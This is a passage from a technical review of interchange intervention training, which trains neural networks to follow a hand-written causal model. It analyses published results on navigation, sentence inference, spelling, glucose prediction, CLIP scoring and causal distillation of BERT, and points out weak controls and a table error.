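| | Interchange | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 5.24 (3.07) | 11.79 (2.57) |
| Length | Behaviour | 5.72 (3.44) | 9.05 (5.28) | 10.20 (6.08) | 25.82 (0.37) |
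| | Interchange | 0.30 (0.21) | 0.19 (0.05) | 4.75 (2.06) | 8.49 (1.53) |

Geiger and colleagues conclude that IIT is "essential" to generalization on this task. The best case for this comes from comparing the last column with the multi-task column, which shows what IIT adds once the classifiers are in place. But the same table also shows what the classifiers add to IIT:

| Test | Gain in behaviour from adding IIT to multi-task | Gain in behaviour from adding multi-task to IIT |
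|---|---|---|
| Colour | 3.46 | 6.25 |
| Size | 35.38 | 9.19 |
| Direction | 14.72 | 14.46 |
| Length | 16.77 | 15.62 |

On direction and length, the classifiers add about as much as IIT, so IIT is no more essential than they are. IIT contributes more than the classifiers only on size. On colour, its gain of 3.46 points is smaller than the standard deviation of the multi-task result, so with three seeds it could easily be noise.

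### Finding the object: colour and size

For colour, the multi-task objective alone does as well as IIT alone on both measures. The interchange score is more surprising, because the multi-task network reaches 68.42% without training on any swaps. Making the variables readable in their slices was apparently enough to make the network use them there. The combined method's interchange score on colour is only a tenth of a point above IIT's, although Geiger and colleagues say it has the best interchange scores by wide margins on all four tests.

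The size result is much stronger. IIT alone beats the multi-task objective by 26 points in behaviour and 19 in interchange score, far more than the variation between seeds. A command with a size word always comes with a distractor of a different size, so a network that found the cylinders but ignored "small" would be right at most about half the time. The standard and multi-task networks scored around 40%, and may have been ignoring the size word in this way. If so, IIT got the network to use the size word in a phrase it had never seen.

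As with the typed swaps on digits, the swaps here can produce a combination withheld from training. Suppose the base command is "walk to the big cylinder" and the source command is "walk to the small square". After a swap of the size variable, the causal model's answer is the path to the small cylinder, and the network trains on that path. A colour swap between "red square" and "yellow circle" can likewise produce a yellow square, but only if the base grid contains one. ReaSCAN guarantees an object of another size but not one of another colour, which may partly explain why IIT helped more with size. Geiger and colleagues don't say whether they removed swaps that produce a withheld combination, or what they did when the new description matched no object.

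An obvious control would be to replace "big" with "small" in the command itself and use the causal model to generate the new answer. Geiger and colleagues report data augmentation for the other two tasks but not for this one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the internal swaps from that of the extra answers.

Earlier results on gSCAN suggest that augmentation could have done well here. Ruis and colleagues tried GECA, a general method that recombines fragments of training examples without a causal model. It raised exact match from 23.51% to 78.77% on a test where the target was a red square, which never occurred as a target in training. It didn't help on the "yellow square" test, where exact match was 34.92% with GECA and 54.96% without it, both with standard deviations of about 39 points. The results differed because GECA had created 83,887 examples with a red square as the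 target, but none in which the command called a yellow square by its colour.

Other architectures handle these combinations without any interchange training. In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) trained a modified transformer on the full ReaSCAN data and got 99.6% on yellow squares and 98.9% on small cylinders. On the same tests, Wu and colleagues report 92.25% and 87.46% for a network that represents the objects as a graph, and 50.36% and 50.98% for their CNN-LSTM. These networks trained on several times as many examples, including commands with relative clauses, so their scores aren't directly comparable with IIT's. But they show that "essential" can at most mean essential for this CNN-LSTM. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) likewise found that a general-purpose transformer did well on most of the tests in gSCAN,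 the older benchmark.

### Getting there: direction and length

The standard network fails on targets to the south-west for a different reason. In the original gSCAN version of this test, Ruis and colleagues also found 0% exact matches, but the network's attention was on the correct cell. The agent typically walked all the way west or all the way south, then failed to turn towards the target. It ended up in the target's row or column 63% of the time.

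The geometry of the task explains why this is hard. The agent starts facing east, and the training sequences go horizontally first and then vertically. The turn at the corner depends on both directions together:

| Target | First leg | Turn at the corner |
|---|---|---|
| North-east | east | left |
| South-east | east | right |
| North-west | west | right |
| South-west (withheld) | west | left |

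A network that turns left for north-east and right in every other case fits all the training data. It could encode both distances perfectly and still get every south-west target wrong. This would account for the multi-task network's score of exactly zero, since its classifiers train it to encode the distances but not the turn.

Swaps can teach the network the turn that was withheld from training. Suppose the base's target is three cells east and two south, and the source's target is one cell west and four north. Replacing the base's horizontal distance with the source's puts the target one cell west and two south. The causal model then outputs turn left twice, walk once, turn left again and walk twice, which includes the withheld turn. If Geiger and colleagues kept such swaps in training, the network was given the missing information and still got only 0.26% of real south-west targets right.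 If they removed them, nothing in the training data determined which way to turn, and the combined method's 14.72% is surprisingly good.

IIT alone also has a higher interchange score on this test (5.24%) than expected from its behaviour. This may be because some swaps change the size, colour or shape and so pick out another object in the grid, often in a familiar direction. Geiger and colleagues report one interchange score per test, not one per variable, so readers can't check whether the distance swaps work at all.

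The length test combines familiar directions with unusually large distances. On a grid of this size, a sequence of more than 10 actions requires a target at least eight steps away, and the longest possible sequence has 13 actions. Geiger and colleagues list length among the tests on which IIT alone beats the multi-task objective, but the difference is 1.15 points and both methods have standard deviations above 5, so that claim has little support. The combined method scores much higher, at 25.82%, with little variation across its three runs.

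However, the combined network's interchange score is only 8.49%. If the network reached distant targets by reading the two distances from their assigned halves of the decoder's first state, it should do about as well when a swap replaces one of those distances. The two measures use different cases, so they aren't directly comparable, but a threefold gap is hard to reconcile with the intended mechanism. More likely, the network also relies on something outside the alignment, such as the decoder's continued access to the grid. Training that aims at a particular structure can evidently improve behaviour without the improvement depending on that structure.

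Geiger and colleagues report neither behavioural nor interchange scores on this task for ordinary test data, where the directions and lengths are familiar. Low scores on the held-out cases could therefore mean either that the structure fails to generalize or that training never installed it.

### The choice of mapping, pairs and causal model

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge how much these results depend on their own choices, including how they mapped variables to hidden states and paired inputs. They add that other causal models also solve the task, and that theirs may not be the best for generalization.

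They don't report scores for the alternatives, how many they tried, or which data they used to choose between them. The published figures therefore describe one successful configuration, and a different mapping could have produced smaller or larger gains. For direction and length, the decoder's first state may be a poor place for the distances, because the decoder can read the grid again at every later step.

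Some evidence from gSCAN favours building in intermediate variables over adding data. Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, used the same baseline network as the original benchmark, with larger layers for the bigger data sets. They invented up to 150 new adverbs and generated examples for them, but the network still couldn't combine a known verb and a known adverb in a new way. A modular version, with separate parts for perception, navigation, interaction and manner of movement, made much better use of the extra data. Its perception part had to output the positions of agent and target explicitly. Their tests involved adverbs, which Geiger and colleagues left out of the direction and length tests, so the result doesn't carry over directly. Still, it means one can't assume augmentation would have matched IIT on all four tests. It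 also suggests comparing IIT on this task with a network that has the causal model's variables built into its architecture and is trained on the same examples.

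## Language inference, spelling and later applications

A network can solve a task perfectly without having the intended structure, at least where its trainers intended it. The clearest case is the third experiment by Geiger and colleagues, on inference between sentences. Data augmentation made the network's answers perfect but left its interchange intervention accuracy very low, whereas IIT brought both close to 100%. Later work has used IIT to teach language models spelling, predict blood glucose and score image descriptions. The behavioural gains range from large to negligible, and there is less evidence about structure.

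### Sentence pairs: perfect answers with a low interchange score

MQNLI (Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference) is a collection of artificial sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". One pair is:

- Every baker happily eats some stale bread.
- Some angry baker does not eat some bread.

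The second sentence means that an angry baker eats no bread, so the label is "contradiction".

The causal model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two sentences' quantified verb phrases. Each phrase consists of the adverb, the verb and the object with its quantifier. Here the phrases are "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread", and the first entails the second. The model then combines this relation with the rest of the two sentences. If every baker happily eats some stale bread, then every baker eats some bread, so no angry baker can fail to eat some bread.

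If the source pair has the phrases reversed, with "eats some bread" in the first sentence and "happily eats some stale bread" in the second, the first phrase no longer entails the second. After the variable is swapped, the causal model treats the base pair as if every baker ate some bread and some angry baker did not happily eat stale bread. Both can be true and neither follows from the other, so the label becomes "neutral". The network has to make the same change even though its input is still the base pair.

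The network is BERT, a pretrained language model with 12 layers and a vector of 768 numbers for each token at each layer. Geiger and colleagues aligned the variable with the vector for the verb of the first sentence, and repeated the experiment at layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. An earlier BERT model had reached about 90% on MQNLI, and swaps suggested that it partly represented the relations between phrases. Geiger and colleagues expected that teaching BERT to represent this relation fully would solve the task. Unlike the new models, the earlier one was also trained on separately labelled phrases, so 90% isn't the baseline for this experiment.

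Geiger and colleagues plot the results by layer and describe them only roughly in the text. When the variable is at layer 6 or later, IIT gives about 100% on both measures, and adding the multi-task classifier gives the best models. When the variable is in the first few layers, even ordinary accuracy is lower. The relation depends on words from both sentences, and a vector that early in the network probably contains little information from them.

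Augmentation also gives perfect answers on this task, so IIT can at most tie with it. Geiger and colleagues nevertheless write that models trained with IIT perform best behaviourally in all three experiments.

The comparison is otherwise the best-controlled of the three. Augmentation moves both verb phrases from one sentence pair into another and uses the causal model to label the result. An interchange intervention moves only the relation between those phrases. Because the causal model uses nothing else about the phrases, both methods produce the same label for the same two examples. The two extra losses also have the same weight. The main difference is whether the recombination happens in the text or in a hidden vector, and this evidently had a large effect on the interchange score.

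Geiger and colleagues conclude that IIT is necessary for a model that is both accurate and interpretable. The result supports a narrower claim, that accuracy does not establish that a network keeps a given variable in a given place. The augmented network might still compute the relation somewhere else, for instance above the object noun or spread over several words. Nothing in its training favoured the verb of the first sentence, and the example pair has 15 words. In the digit task, where the architecture already kept the variables at their assigned sites, an augmented network scored 92% on held-out swaps.

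To find out, one would have to search the augmented network for a better site without changing its weights. Methods for this now exist. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains an invertible map of the hidden state, so that swapping a few of the map's coordinates transfers a feature from one prompt to another. Muratore and Mathis learn a small subspace for the same purpose.

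The high score for IIT needs a similar qualification, because the training optimises the quantity that the score measures. Scoring on an evaluation set rules out simple memorisation of the training pairs, but the augmented network was not trained on swaps, so the IIT network's higher score is unsurprising.

Even so, this result is better evidence of installed structure than the one on digits. After the swap at layer 6, the vectors above all the other words still come from the base pair, so the upper layers could work out the old relation again. A score near 100% means that the old relation seldom determines the answer, provided that enough of the scored swaps should change the label. Geiger and colleagues don't give that proportion for the evaluation, but the "very low" score for augmentation suggests that it was high, since even a network that ignores swaps passes those that shouldn't change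 the label. Success at three different layers also makes it less likely that the result depended on a lucky choice of site.

However, the experiment tests only one variable, so it leaves open how BERT derives the relation from the words and how it handles the subjects of the sentences. Scores can differ greatly between variables of the same algorithm. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests GPT-2 on completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Under a published algorithm for this task, the unmodified model scores 99.5% for the output variable but only 64.5% for an intermediate one.

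*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) also shows that correct behaviour does not guarantee the intended structure. It examines language models trained to report their own internal signals, such as the activation of a neuron. Models trained only on correct reports did well on naturally occurring signals but much less well when researchers set the signal, and in one variant they fell to chance. Adding another loss to the training closed most of the gap without harming reports on natural signals.

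### Teaching subword models to spell

Most language models read text in tokens, usually whole words or pieces of words. The model receives each token as a single symbol, so it has no direct access to the letters. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that even the best of these models get the letters of a token wrong about 10% of the time. They used IIT to teach T5-small, a model with 60 million parameters, which letters its tokens contain.

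The causal model has one variable for each letter. To reverse a string, it reads the letters into these variables and outputs them in the opposite order. The alignment uses the first layer of T5's encoder, where each token has a 512-dimensional vector. It divides half of this vector into 16 slots of 16 dimensions, one for each letter that a token can contain, and leaves the other half for everything else. The swaps are typed, so a letter can move from any slot to any other. If the base is "abc" and the source is "def", putting the source's first letter into the base's third slot should change the output from "cba" to "dba".

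Training often swaps several letters at once, up to eight in the simpler tasks and up to 64 in the longest. This partly addresses the limitation of objectives that test one variable at a time.

There are six tasks:

1. Reversal: "txpraa" becomes "aarpxt".
2. Unit conversion: 1.23 m becomes 123 cm, which only requires moving the decimal point.
3. Unscrambling: "tkneti" becomes "kitten".
4. Single-word spelling correction: "misspellde" becomes "misspelled".
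5. Spelling correction in context: "actuall" becomes "actual" before "name" but "actually" before "happy".
6. Word search: the model gets a definition and 24 letters, and has to find a matching word written backwards among them.

Huang and colleagues compared IIT with ordinary training of the same model, with versions of T5 that read or write single letters, and with ByT5, a larger model pretrained on characters. The table gives the percentage of outputs that are entirely correct. "Letter input" is T5 reading letters and writing ordinary tokens. "Seen" and "unseen" indicate whether the input tokens occurred in training.

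| Task and test | Standard T5 | T5 + IIT | Letter input | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, seen | 49.29 | 59.72 | 53.42 | 99.22 |
| Reversal, unseen | 0.25 | 28.01 | 17.94 | 99.09 |
| Unit conversion, seen | 86.84 | 95.02 | 94.07 | 99.68 |
| Unit conversion, unseen | 65.00 | 67.65 | 79.08 | 84.39 |
| Unscrambling, seen | 97.80 | 98.97 | 99.46 | 99.19 |
| Unscrambling, unseen | 2.91 | 72.63 | 72.96 | 74.71 |
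| Spelling, seen | 69.29 | 77.02 | 78.54 | 76.14 |
| Spelling, unseen | 63.21 | 63.91 | 82.08 | 80.08 |
| Spelling, real errors | 44.85 | 51.79 | 55.59 | 31.32 |
| Spelling where context decides | 36.59 | 46.55 | 45.26 | 33.66 |
| Word search, unseen | 24.07 | 61.27 | 85.74 | 68.62 |
| Word search, hardest version | 64.13 | 64.82 | 51.11 | 57.52 |

IIT improves on standard T5 in every row. It beats all the other baselines only on the context-dependent spelling test and the hardest word search, where it leads the next best model in the table by 1.3 and 0.7 points. Huang and colleagues average over runs but don't report the spread, so these two leads may not be reliable. GPT-3, a far larger model that they prompted with examples rather than trained, got 78.4% on the context-dependent test.

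The gains in spelling correction are more interesting than the rankings, because they can't easily be explained, as the digit results can, by swaps supplying combinations missing from the training data. For reversal and unit conversion, the causal model can label any recombination of letters. For tasks with more complicated causal models, presumably the four that depend on English words, Huang and colleagues kept a swap only if the recombined letters matched an input already in the training data, and they reused that input's label. These swaps added no new pairs of input and answer, yet exact accuracy on spelling correction rose by 7.7 points on single words with seen tokens and by 10 points where the right correction depends on context.

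Interchange interventions may not have been the only way to get the improvement. A multi-task objective that trained classifiers to read each letter from its slot might have worked, but Huang and colleagues didn't try one. They also report no data augmentation, an omission that matters most for reversal and unit conversion. Training with IIT took about 2.5 times as long as standard training, though they trained every model until it converged.

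IIT raises accuracy on unseen tokens by about 28 points on average, but the IIT model is given each token's spelling, while standard T5 gets only the token. IIT alone doesn't teach T5 to spell a token it has never seen, so Huang and colleagues average the vectors for each letter over 2,000 training examples. At test time, they replace the unseen token with random familiar ones and write the averaged vectors for the correct letters into the letter slots. A T5 model that reads letters is a fairer comparison because it also receives the spelling. It beats IIT on four of the five unseen tests in the table, although the two are practically equal on unscrambling.

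However, the same procedure is a useful test of structure. The unused half of the vector comes from the random substitute token, which has the wrong letters. If the model had relied mainly on that half, it could hardly have unscrambled 72.63% of the words correctly. The averaged vectors are also new to the model, since no single input produced them. In a version that writes its output letter by letter, this method reversed 87.72% of unseen strings, compared with 5.73% without IIT. This is strong evidence that the slots carry letters in a form the rest of the model uses.

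Huang and colleagues base their claim about internal structure on plots. They project the slot vectors onto two dimensions and find that the vectors cluster by letter regardless of position, with vowels mostly separate from consonants. Vectors from the standard model form no such clusters. Like a probe, these plots show only that the information is present. They report no interchange accuracy for any of the six tasks.

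### Glucose prediction: a simulator as the causal model

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) used IIT to train a network that predicts the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. The causal model is a physiological simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted as a substitute for some preclinical trials. Its equations track 13 quantities, such as glucose in the stomach, glucose in the blood and insulin in the liver.

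The simulator runs step by step through time, but the network makes its prediction in a single step. Esponera and Cinà therefore collapsed the time dimension, which left two loops in the causal graph, and then deleted terms from the equations to break them. The main network has 13 small modules connected in the same way as the variables of this amended simulator, and each module's output aligns with one variable. They used only simulated patients, 160 for training and 30 others for testing, with ten random seeds.

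The table gives the mean absolute error in mg/dL, with standard deviations in brackets. The "parallel" network has the same 13 modules but no connections between them, and it was trained against the unamended simulator.

| Minutes after breakfast | Connected, IIT | Connected, standard | Parallel, IIT | Parallel, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.04 (1.67) | 12.93 (2.87) | 9.83 (1.55) | 10.25 (1.57) |
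| 45 | 16.98 (2.31) | 17.55 (1.82) | 19.52 (1.65) | 20.15 (2.29) |
| 60 | 22.01 (2.85) | 23.30 (5.12) | 27.36 (1.37) | 28.00 (2.38) |
| 120 | 19.03 (1.57) | 19.39 (3.50) | 31.50 (1.64) | 43.39 (33.00) |

In the connected network, IIT reduces the error by between 0.4 and 1.3 mg/dL, always less than the standard deviation. Esponera and Cinà say they didn't test for statistical significance because the sample was small. According to their table, the root mean squared errors that remain after IIT at the two shortest horizons are about 16 and 23 mg/dL, though their text describes these figures as reductions.

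The parallel network's results make it hard to attribute even these small gains to the causal structure. This network has no connections between its modules, so it can't reproduce the simulator's graph, yet IIT lowers its average error at every horizon too. The reductions at the first three horizons are about as small as in the connected network, and the large one at 120 minutes coincides with very unstable standard training. IIT may simply be acting as a regulariser, making training steadier whatever the graph. Esponera and Cinà found no consistent gain across architectures and measures with the unamended simulator. With a smaller connected network, IIT increased the mean absolute error at the three longer horizons.

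The control is standard training alone, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the swaps from that of the extra answers the simulator provides. Esponera and Cinà don't report interchange accuracy, which would need a tolerance because glucose is a continuous quantity. They report the error after swaps for each module, between 1.1 and 2.4 mg/dL, but only for networks trained with IIT. It's unclear how these figures relate to the ordinary errors of 12 mg/dL and more, given that swapping an input with itself is an ordinary prediction. At 30 minutes, nine of the 12 modules listed have exactly the same average error, as one would expect if swapping most modules hardly affected the output.

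Esponera and Cinà note that the loss never reaches zero, so they don't claim a complete causal abstraction. *CAuSE* (2025), a paper on explaining classifiers that combine several kinds of input, is less careful about this condition and describes IIT as a guarantee that matching interventions have analogous effects. Esponera and Cinà also warn that IIT will align a network with a mistaken causal model as readily as with a correct one. This matters for their own network because the deleted loops are part of how glucose and insulin regulate each other.

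### Descriptions and captions in CLIP

CLIP is a model that scores how well a text matches an image. In *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024) wanted to use it to judge texts written for blind and low-vision people. These readers need a description that can replace the image, whereas a caption adds information for people who can see it. The original CLIP scored the description higher than the caption for only 49.4% of images, no better than chance. Three of the researchers had also worked on the original IIT paper, so this new application is not independent of that work.

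The causal model has one intermediate variable, the purpose of the text, with the values "describe" and "caption". It requires only that an image's description score higher than its caption, so swapping the purpose should raise or lower the score, but by no fixed amount. In training, CLIP scores an image with its caption, then scores the same pair again with part of its hidden state taken from the description. The loss favours a higher score the second time. A matching loss works in the opposite direction. The experimenters choose the layer and the number of dimensions, and training determines which directions in that layer carry the variable.

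As a control, Zur and colleagues trained CLIP to score descriptions above captions directly, without swaps. The control did this slightly better than the IIT model. When they trained only a small set of added weights, it scored the description higher about 90% of the time, compared with about 86% for the IIT model. The IIT model kept slightly more of CLIP's original ability on three image classification tasks, about 82% against 80%. Both models' scores agreed better than the original CLIP's with ratings by blind and low-vision people. The correlation with their overall rating rose from 0.08 for the original CLIP to 0.29 for the control and 0.20 for the IIT model, but the ratings came from just 16 people and covered 68 descriptions.

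Zur and colleagues don't report interchange accuracy either, but they do test the structure in a way that differs from the training objective. They measure how much each word contributes to the score, counting first only the influence that passes through the learned directions and then only the influence that bypasses them. If the directions carry the purpose of the text, words that are easy to visualise should contribute more through them, because descriptions use more such words. In the IIT model, the correlation between a word's contribution and how easily it evokes a mental image is 0.23 through the directions and 0.03 around them. In the control, the corresponding correlations are 0.24 and 0.30.

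IIT thus seems to have kept the distinction in its assigned place, while the control spread it more widely and had slightly better behaviour. Ease of visualisation is only a rough proxy for purpose, and Zur and colleagues caution against drawing general conclusions from one model and one dataset. But the test also measures what bypasses the assigned site, which a score based only on swaps might miss.

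## Distilling language models by matching responses to swaps

In most of the experiments so far, people wrote the causal model by hand. A large language model can also serve as the causal model, with a smaller network learning to respond to swaps as the large one does. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Causal Distillation for Language Models* to improve distillation, which trains a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher model. Their students did slightly better on all the benchmarks than students from standard distillation. But the paper doesn't report how often student and teacher agree after a swap, so the scores don't show whether the student copied the teacher's causal structure.

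### One training step

The teacher is the 12-layer version of BERT, which learned to fill in hidden, or masked, words. Wu and colleagues start from the recipe behind DistilBERT, a widely used six-layer student of BERT. It adds up three losses:

- The masked-word loss is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and the word actually in the text.
- The imitation loss is the cross-entropy between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for each possible word, after softening both.
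- The cosine loss penalises differences in direction between the two models' final-layer vectors.

Wu and colleagues add a fourth loss with the same weight and call it DIITO, for "distillation interchange intervention training objective". One training step works as follows.

1. The software draws a source text and a base text, then picks one student layer and 30% of the token positions.
2. It performs the swap in the teacher, at those positions in the layers aligned with the chosen student layer. The teacher then gives a probability for each possible word.
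3. It performs the matching swap in the student, with the same texts and positions but the student's own states.
4. The loss compares the two swapped outputs, and the gradient updates only the student.

In the paper's illustration, the base is "I ate some" followed by a masked word, and the source is "The water … solid" with the verb masked. After the second token's states are swapped, the teacher predicts "pizza" and the student predicts "salad". Training pushes the student towards "pizza".

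In the notation used for IIT,

$$L_{\text{DIITO}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{CE}\big(\text{IntInv}(\text{Student}, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(\text{Teacher}, b, s, \Pi(V))\big),$$

where V is a set of student neurons, Π(V) is the set of teacher neurons aligned with it, and CE is the softened cross-entropy. One variant adds a fifth loss, which applies the cosine comparison to the final-layer vectors of the two swapped runs.

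### A teacher in place of a causal model

The formula looks like the IIT loss, but DIITO trains the simpler model (the student) to match a fixed complex network (the teacher), whereas ordinary IIT trains the complex network to match a fixed simple model. Wu and colleagues want the student to become a causal abstraction of the teacher. The causal proxy models in the next section also imitate another network.

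A teacher network has no variables with a known meaning. Each swap moves whatever BERT stores at certain tokens in certain layers. Even if the smaller network matched it perfectly, it would therefore be about as hard to interpret as BERT.

In distillation, there is also no correct answer after a swap. A symbolic model's answer follows from a rule that the experimenter believes, whereas "pizza" is only how BERT reacts to a mixture of two sentences, a state that never arose in its training. Some of these reactions may reflect how BERT normally works, but others may be accidents that there is no reason to train a student to copy.

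Geiger and colleagues proved that an IIT loss of zero implies causal abstraction, but a student can't reach zero on this loss. For a teacher distribution p and a student distribution q,

$$\text{CE}(p, q) = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where H(p) is the teacher's own uncertainty and the KL divergence measures how far q is from p. The teacher always gives some probability to more than one word, so H(p) is above zero. The condition to check is whether the KL divergence is zero for every pair of texts. *CAuSE*, which also matches two neural networks under swaps, uses the KL divergence as its loss.

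### Full, middle and late alignments

Wu and colleagues tried three alignments. The layer numbers below start from 0, as in their formulas.

| Alignment | Student layers | Teacher layers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | all | all 12, in consecutive blocks of equal size |
| Middle | the middle layer | the middle layer |
| Late | 1 and 2 | 10 and 11 |

The published formulas fit the three-layer student, whose last two layers are 1 and 2, counting from 0. For a six-layer student, the formula for the full alignment would refer to teacher layers that don't exist, so Wu and colleagues must have adapted it. They don't say whether they also adapted the late alignment. If they didn't, the late alignment paired two fairly early student layers with the teacher's last two.

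The full alignment also has a problem at the top of the network, where the last layer of the six-layer student corresponds to the teacher's last two layers. When a swap changes some tokens in the teacher's second-to-last layer, the teacher's last layer can pass the change on to other tokens through attention. The student has no later layer that can do this, so no student could match the teacher on every swap unless the pasted states had no effect on the teacher's last layer.

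### Results for the six-layer student

The students have three or six layers, each as wide as the teacher's, and start with weights copied from some of the teacher's layers. Wu and colleagues distilled them for three epochs on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens.

Wu and colleagues report averages over 15 runs, but according to their appendix, these come from three distillations, each fine-tuned five times. The 15 runs are therefore not fully independent, and the perplexity figures are based on three runs.

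Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the masked words, and lower is better. GLUE averages eight language understanding tasks, CoNLL-2003 tests how well a model recognizes names, and SQuAD tests how well it answers questions. The table gives the results for the six-layer student on development data, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training | Perplexity | GLUE | CoNLL F1 | SQuAD exact match |
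|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.69 (1.51) | 75.80 (0.42) | 92.12 (0.23) | 70.23 (0.75) |
| DIITO, middle | 14.32 (0.12) | 76.71 (0.47) | 92.47 (0.19) | 71.93 (0.31) |
| DIITO, late | 14.93 (0.23) | 76.80 (0.34) | 92.36 (0.27) | 71.47 (0.28) |
| DIITO, full | 13.59 (0.25) | 76.67 (0.21) | 92.35 (0.24) | 71.96 (0.29) |
| Full, random tokens | 13.95 (0.18) | 76.84 (0.29) | 92.41 (0.24) | 71.90 (0.54) |
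| Full, masked tokens | 13.99 (0.16) | 76.80 (0.32) | 92.45 (0.18) | 71.77 (0.59) |
| Full, extra cosine loss | 13.45 (0.19) | 77.14 (0.37) | 92.35 (0.24) | 71.94 (0.31) |

The plain full version swaps consecutive tokens, while the versions in the next two rows swap random or masked ones. All six versions of DIITO beat standard distillation in every column, so the improvement is unlikely to be just noise.

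It is easy to misread its size. In their introduction, Wu and colleagues claim gains of 1.77% on GLUE, 0.38% on CoNLL and 2.46% on SQuAD, and these are relative changes:

| Measure | Standard | Best DIITO | Gain in points | Gain relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 75.80 | 77.14 | 1.34 | 1.34 / 75.80 = 1.77% |
| CoNLL F1 | 92.12 | 92.47 | 0.35 | 0.35 / 92.12 = 0.38% |
| SQuAD exact match | 70.23 | 71.96 | 1.73 | 1.73 / 70.23 = 2.46% |

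The claimed 2.24-point improvement in perplexity, by contrast, is an absolute difference. It is also the least certain, because the standard student's three runs vary so much that one poor run could account for much of it.

The best scores come from three different versions of DIITO, and picking the best of six versions on development data makes the method look slightly better than it is. The version with the extra cosine loss comes close to the best score in every column, which reduces this concern.

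Nearly half the gain on GLUE comes from one task, CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The CoLA score rises from 40.43 to 45.17. The average gain on the other seven tasks is 0.85 points.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the richest alignment brings the largest gains. This holds for perplexity, but on GLUE the plain full alignment scores lowest of the six versions, and the differences between alignments are only about as large as the variation between runs.

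### An error in the three-layer results

The three-layer student also improves with the full alignment. Its perplexity falls from 29.51 to 24.85, and its GLUE average rises from 67.42 to 69.36. More than 60% of the GLUE gain comes from STS-B, a sentence-similarity task.

One entry for this student is almost certainly wrong. The paper's table gives the standard student's exact match on SQuAD as 26.04 (0.93), against about 58.7 for all three DIITO students. But 26.04 (0.93) is also the perplexity of the DIITO student in the next row. The standard student's F1 is 68.38, only about two points below the DIITO students' F1. Their exact match is 11 to 12 points below their F1, so a value near 57 would fit for the standard student. The entry looks like a copying error, which makes the apparent gain of nearly 33 points unreliable. It appears in both the preprint and the published version.

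### The claim about 97% less data

Wu and colleagues also say that DIITO keeps 97% of DistilBERT's performance on GLUE with 97% less training data. Both figures are correct. DIITO scores 77.14, which is 96.9% of the original DistilBERT's 79.59, and it trains on 0.1 billion tokens, about 3% of the 3.3 billion used for DistilBERT. But standard distillation on the same small dataset reaches 75.80, or 95.2%, so most of the apparent data efficiency does not come from swaps.

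The saving also covers only the distillation stage. The student begins with layers from a teacher that had itself trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

It is unknown whether DIITO still helps with the full dataset. The project's code documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *Causal-Distill* reproduces, has an empty row for DIITO on 3.3 billion tokens. A further release, *Causal Distill XXS* (2022), extends the method to teachers already fine-tuned on a task but gives no results.

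### Missing controls

Training a DIITO student takes more computation than training a standard one. For each text, standard distillation needs one pass through the teacher and one through the student. The swapped runs add at least one more pass through each model, and the student's swapped run needs its own gradient. Wu and colleagues report that training with the new losses took about nine hours on four A100 GPUs, but they give no time for the baseline. A fair comparison would train the standard student until it had used as much computation as the DIITO student.

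DIITO also gives the student extra information about the teacher's outputs. To separate the effect of this information from that of the internal swaps, one could replace 30% of the tokens in one text with tokens from another and train the student on the teacher's output for the mixed text. This control would play the same role as data augmentation in the digit and sentence experiments.

A small student project at Stanford offers some evidence on what the swaps contribute. Starshak, in *Few-Shot Causal Distillation*, trained six-layer students on 10% of the data for four GLUE tasks, with teachers already fine-tuned on each task. Wu was an external mentor, so this isn't an independent replication. DIITO improved three of the four tasks:

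| Task | Without DIITO | DIITO |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 15.04 | 28.52 |
| MRPC | 72.00 | 71.01 |
| QNLI | 83.29 | 86.73 |
| SST-2 | 86.81 | 89.79 |

On SST-2, a film-review sentiment task, Starshak then replaced the source text with random vectors, mixing the same vectors into both models' states in random proportions. The student still reached 89.22%, keeping about four fifths of DIITO's gain over the baseline.

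Random vectors carry no information from another sentence. If they work nearly as well, the student may benefit mainly from learning how the teacher responds to disturbances in general. That is still a causal property of the teacher, but it is much less specific than the role of particular representations. The result is tentative because Starshak ran few tests and used stronger regularization for the random vectors than for the other methods.

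Another missing control is a deliberately wrong alignment, such as one that pairs early student layers with late teacher layers and late with early. If it helped just as much, the gains couldn't come from copying the teacher's layer-by-layer organisation. Wu and colleagues may have accidentally run a similar test. If they used the late alignment as printed for the six-layer student, the student's GLUE score of 76.80 suggests that matching depth hardly matters for that benchmark.

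### Evidence that the student copied the structure

The most direct test would be to measure interchange intervention accuracy on new texts, with the teacher as the causal model. The DIITO student would have to beat both a standard student and the score expected if swaps had no effect.

Wu and colleagues report no such score. Their appendix contains the loss formulas, training details and results for each GLUE task. The evaluation scripts listed on Ecosyste.ms cover masked-word prediction and the three benchmarks, and none runs swaps.

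The comparison with a standard student is essential because ordinary distillation can carry over much of the teacher's internal organisation. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared how the language model GPT-2 and its six-layer student DistilGPT-2 continue a sequence of numbers. They looked for circuits, small sets of components that carry out a task, and tested the components by disabling them. In the teacher, an attention head in layer 9 helps find the next number. A head in the student's layer 4 does much the same, but the student relies on it more. Disabling this head cuts the student's preference for the right answer by 78%, while disabling the teacher's head cuts the teacher's preference by 35%. Another teacher head has no counterpart in the student, and one student component combines the work of two in the teacher.

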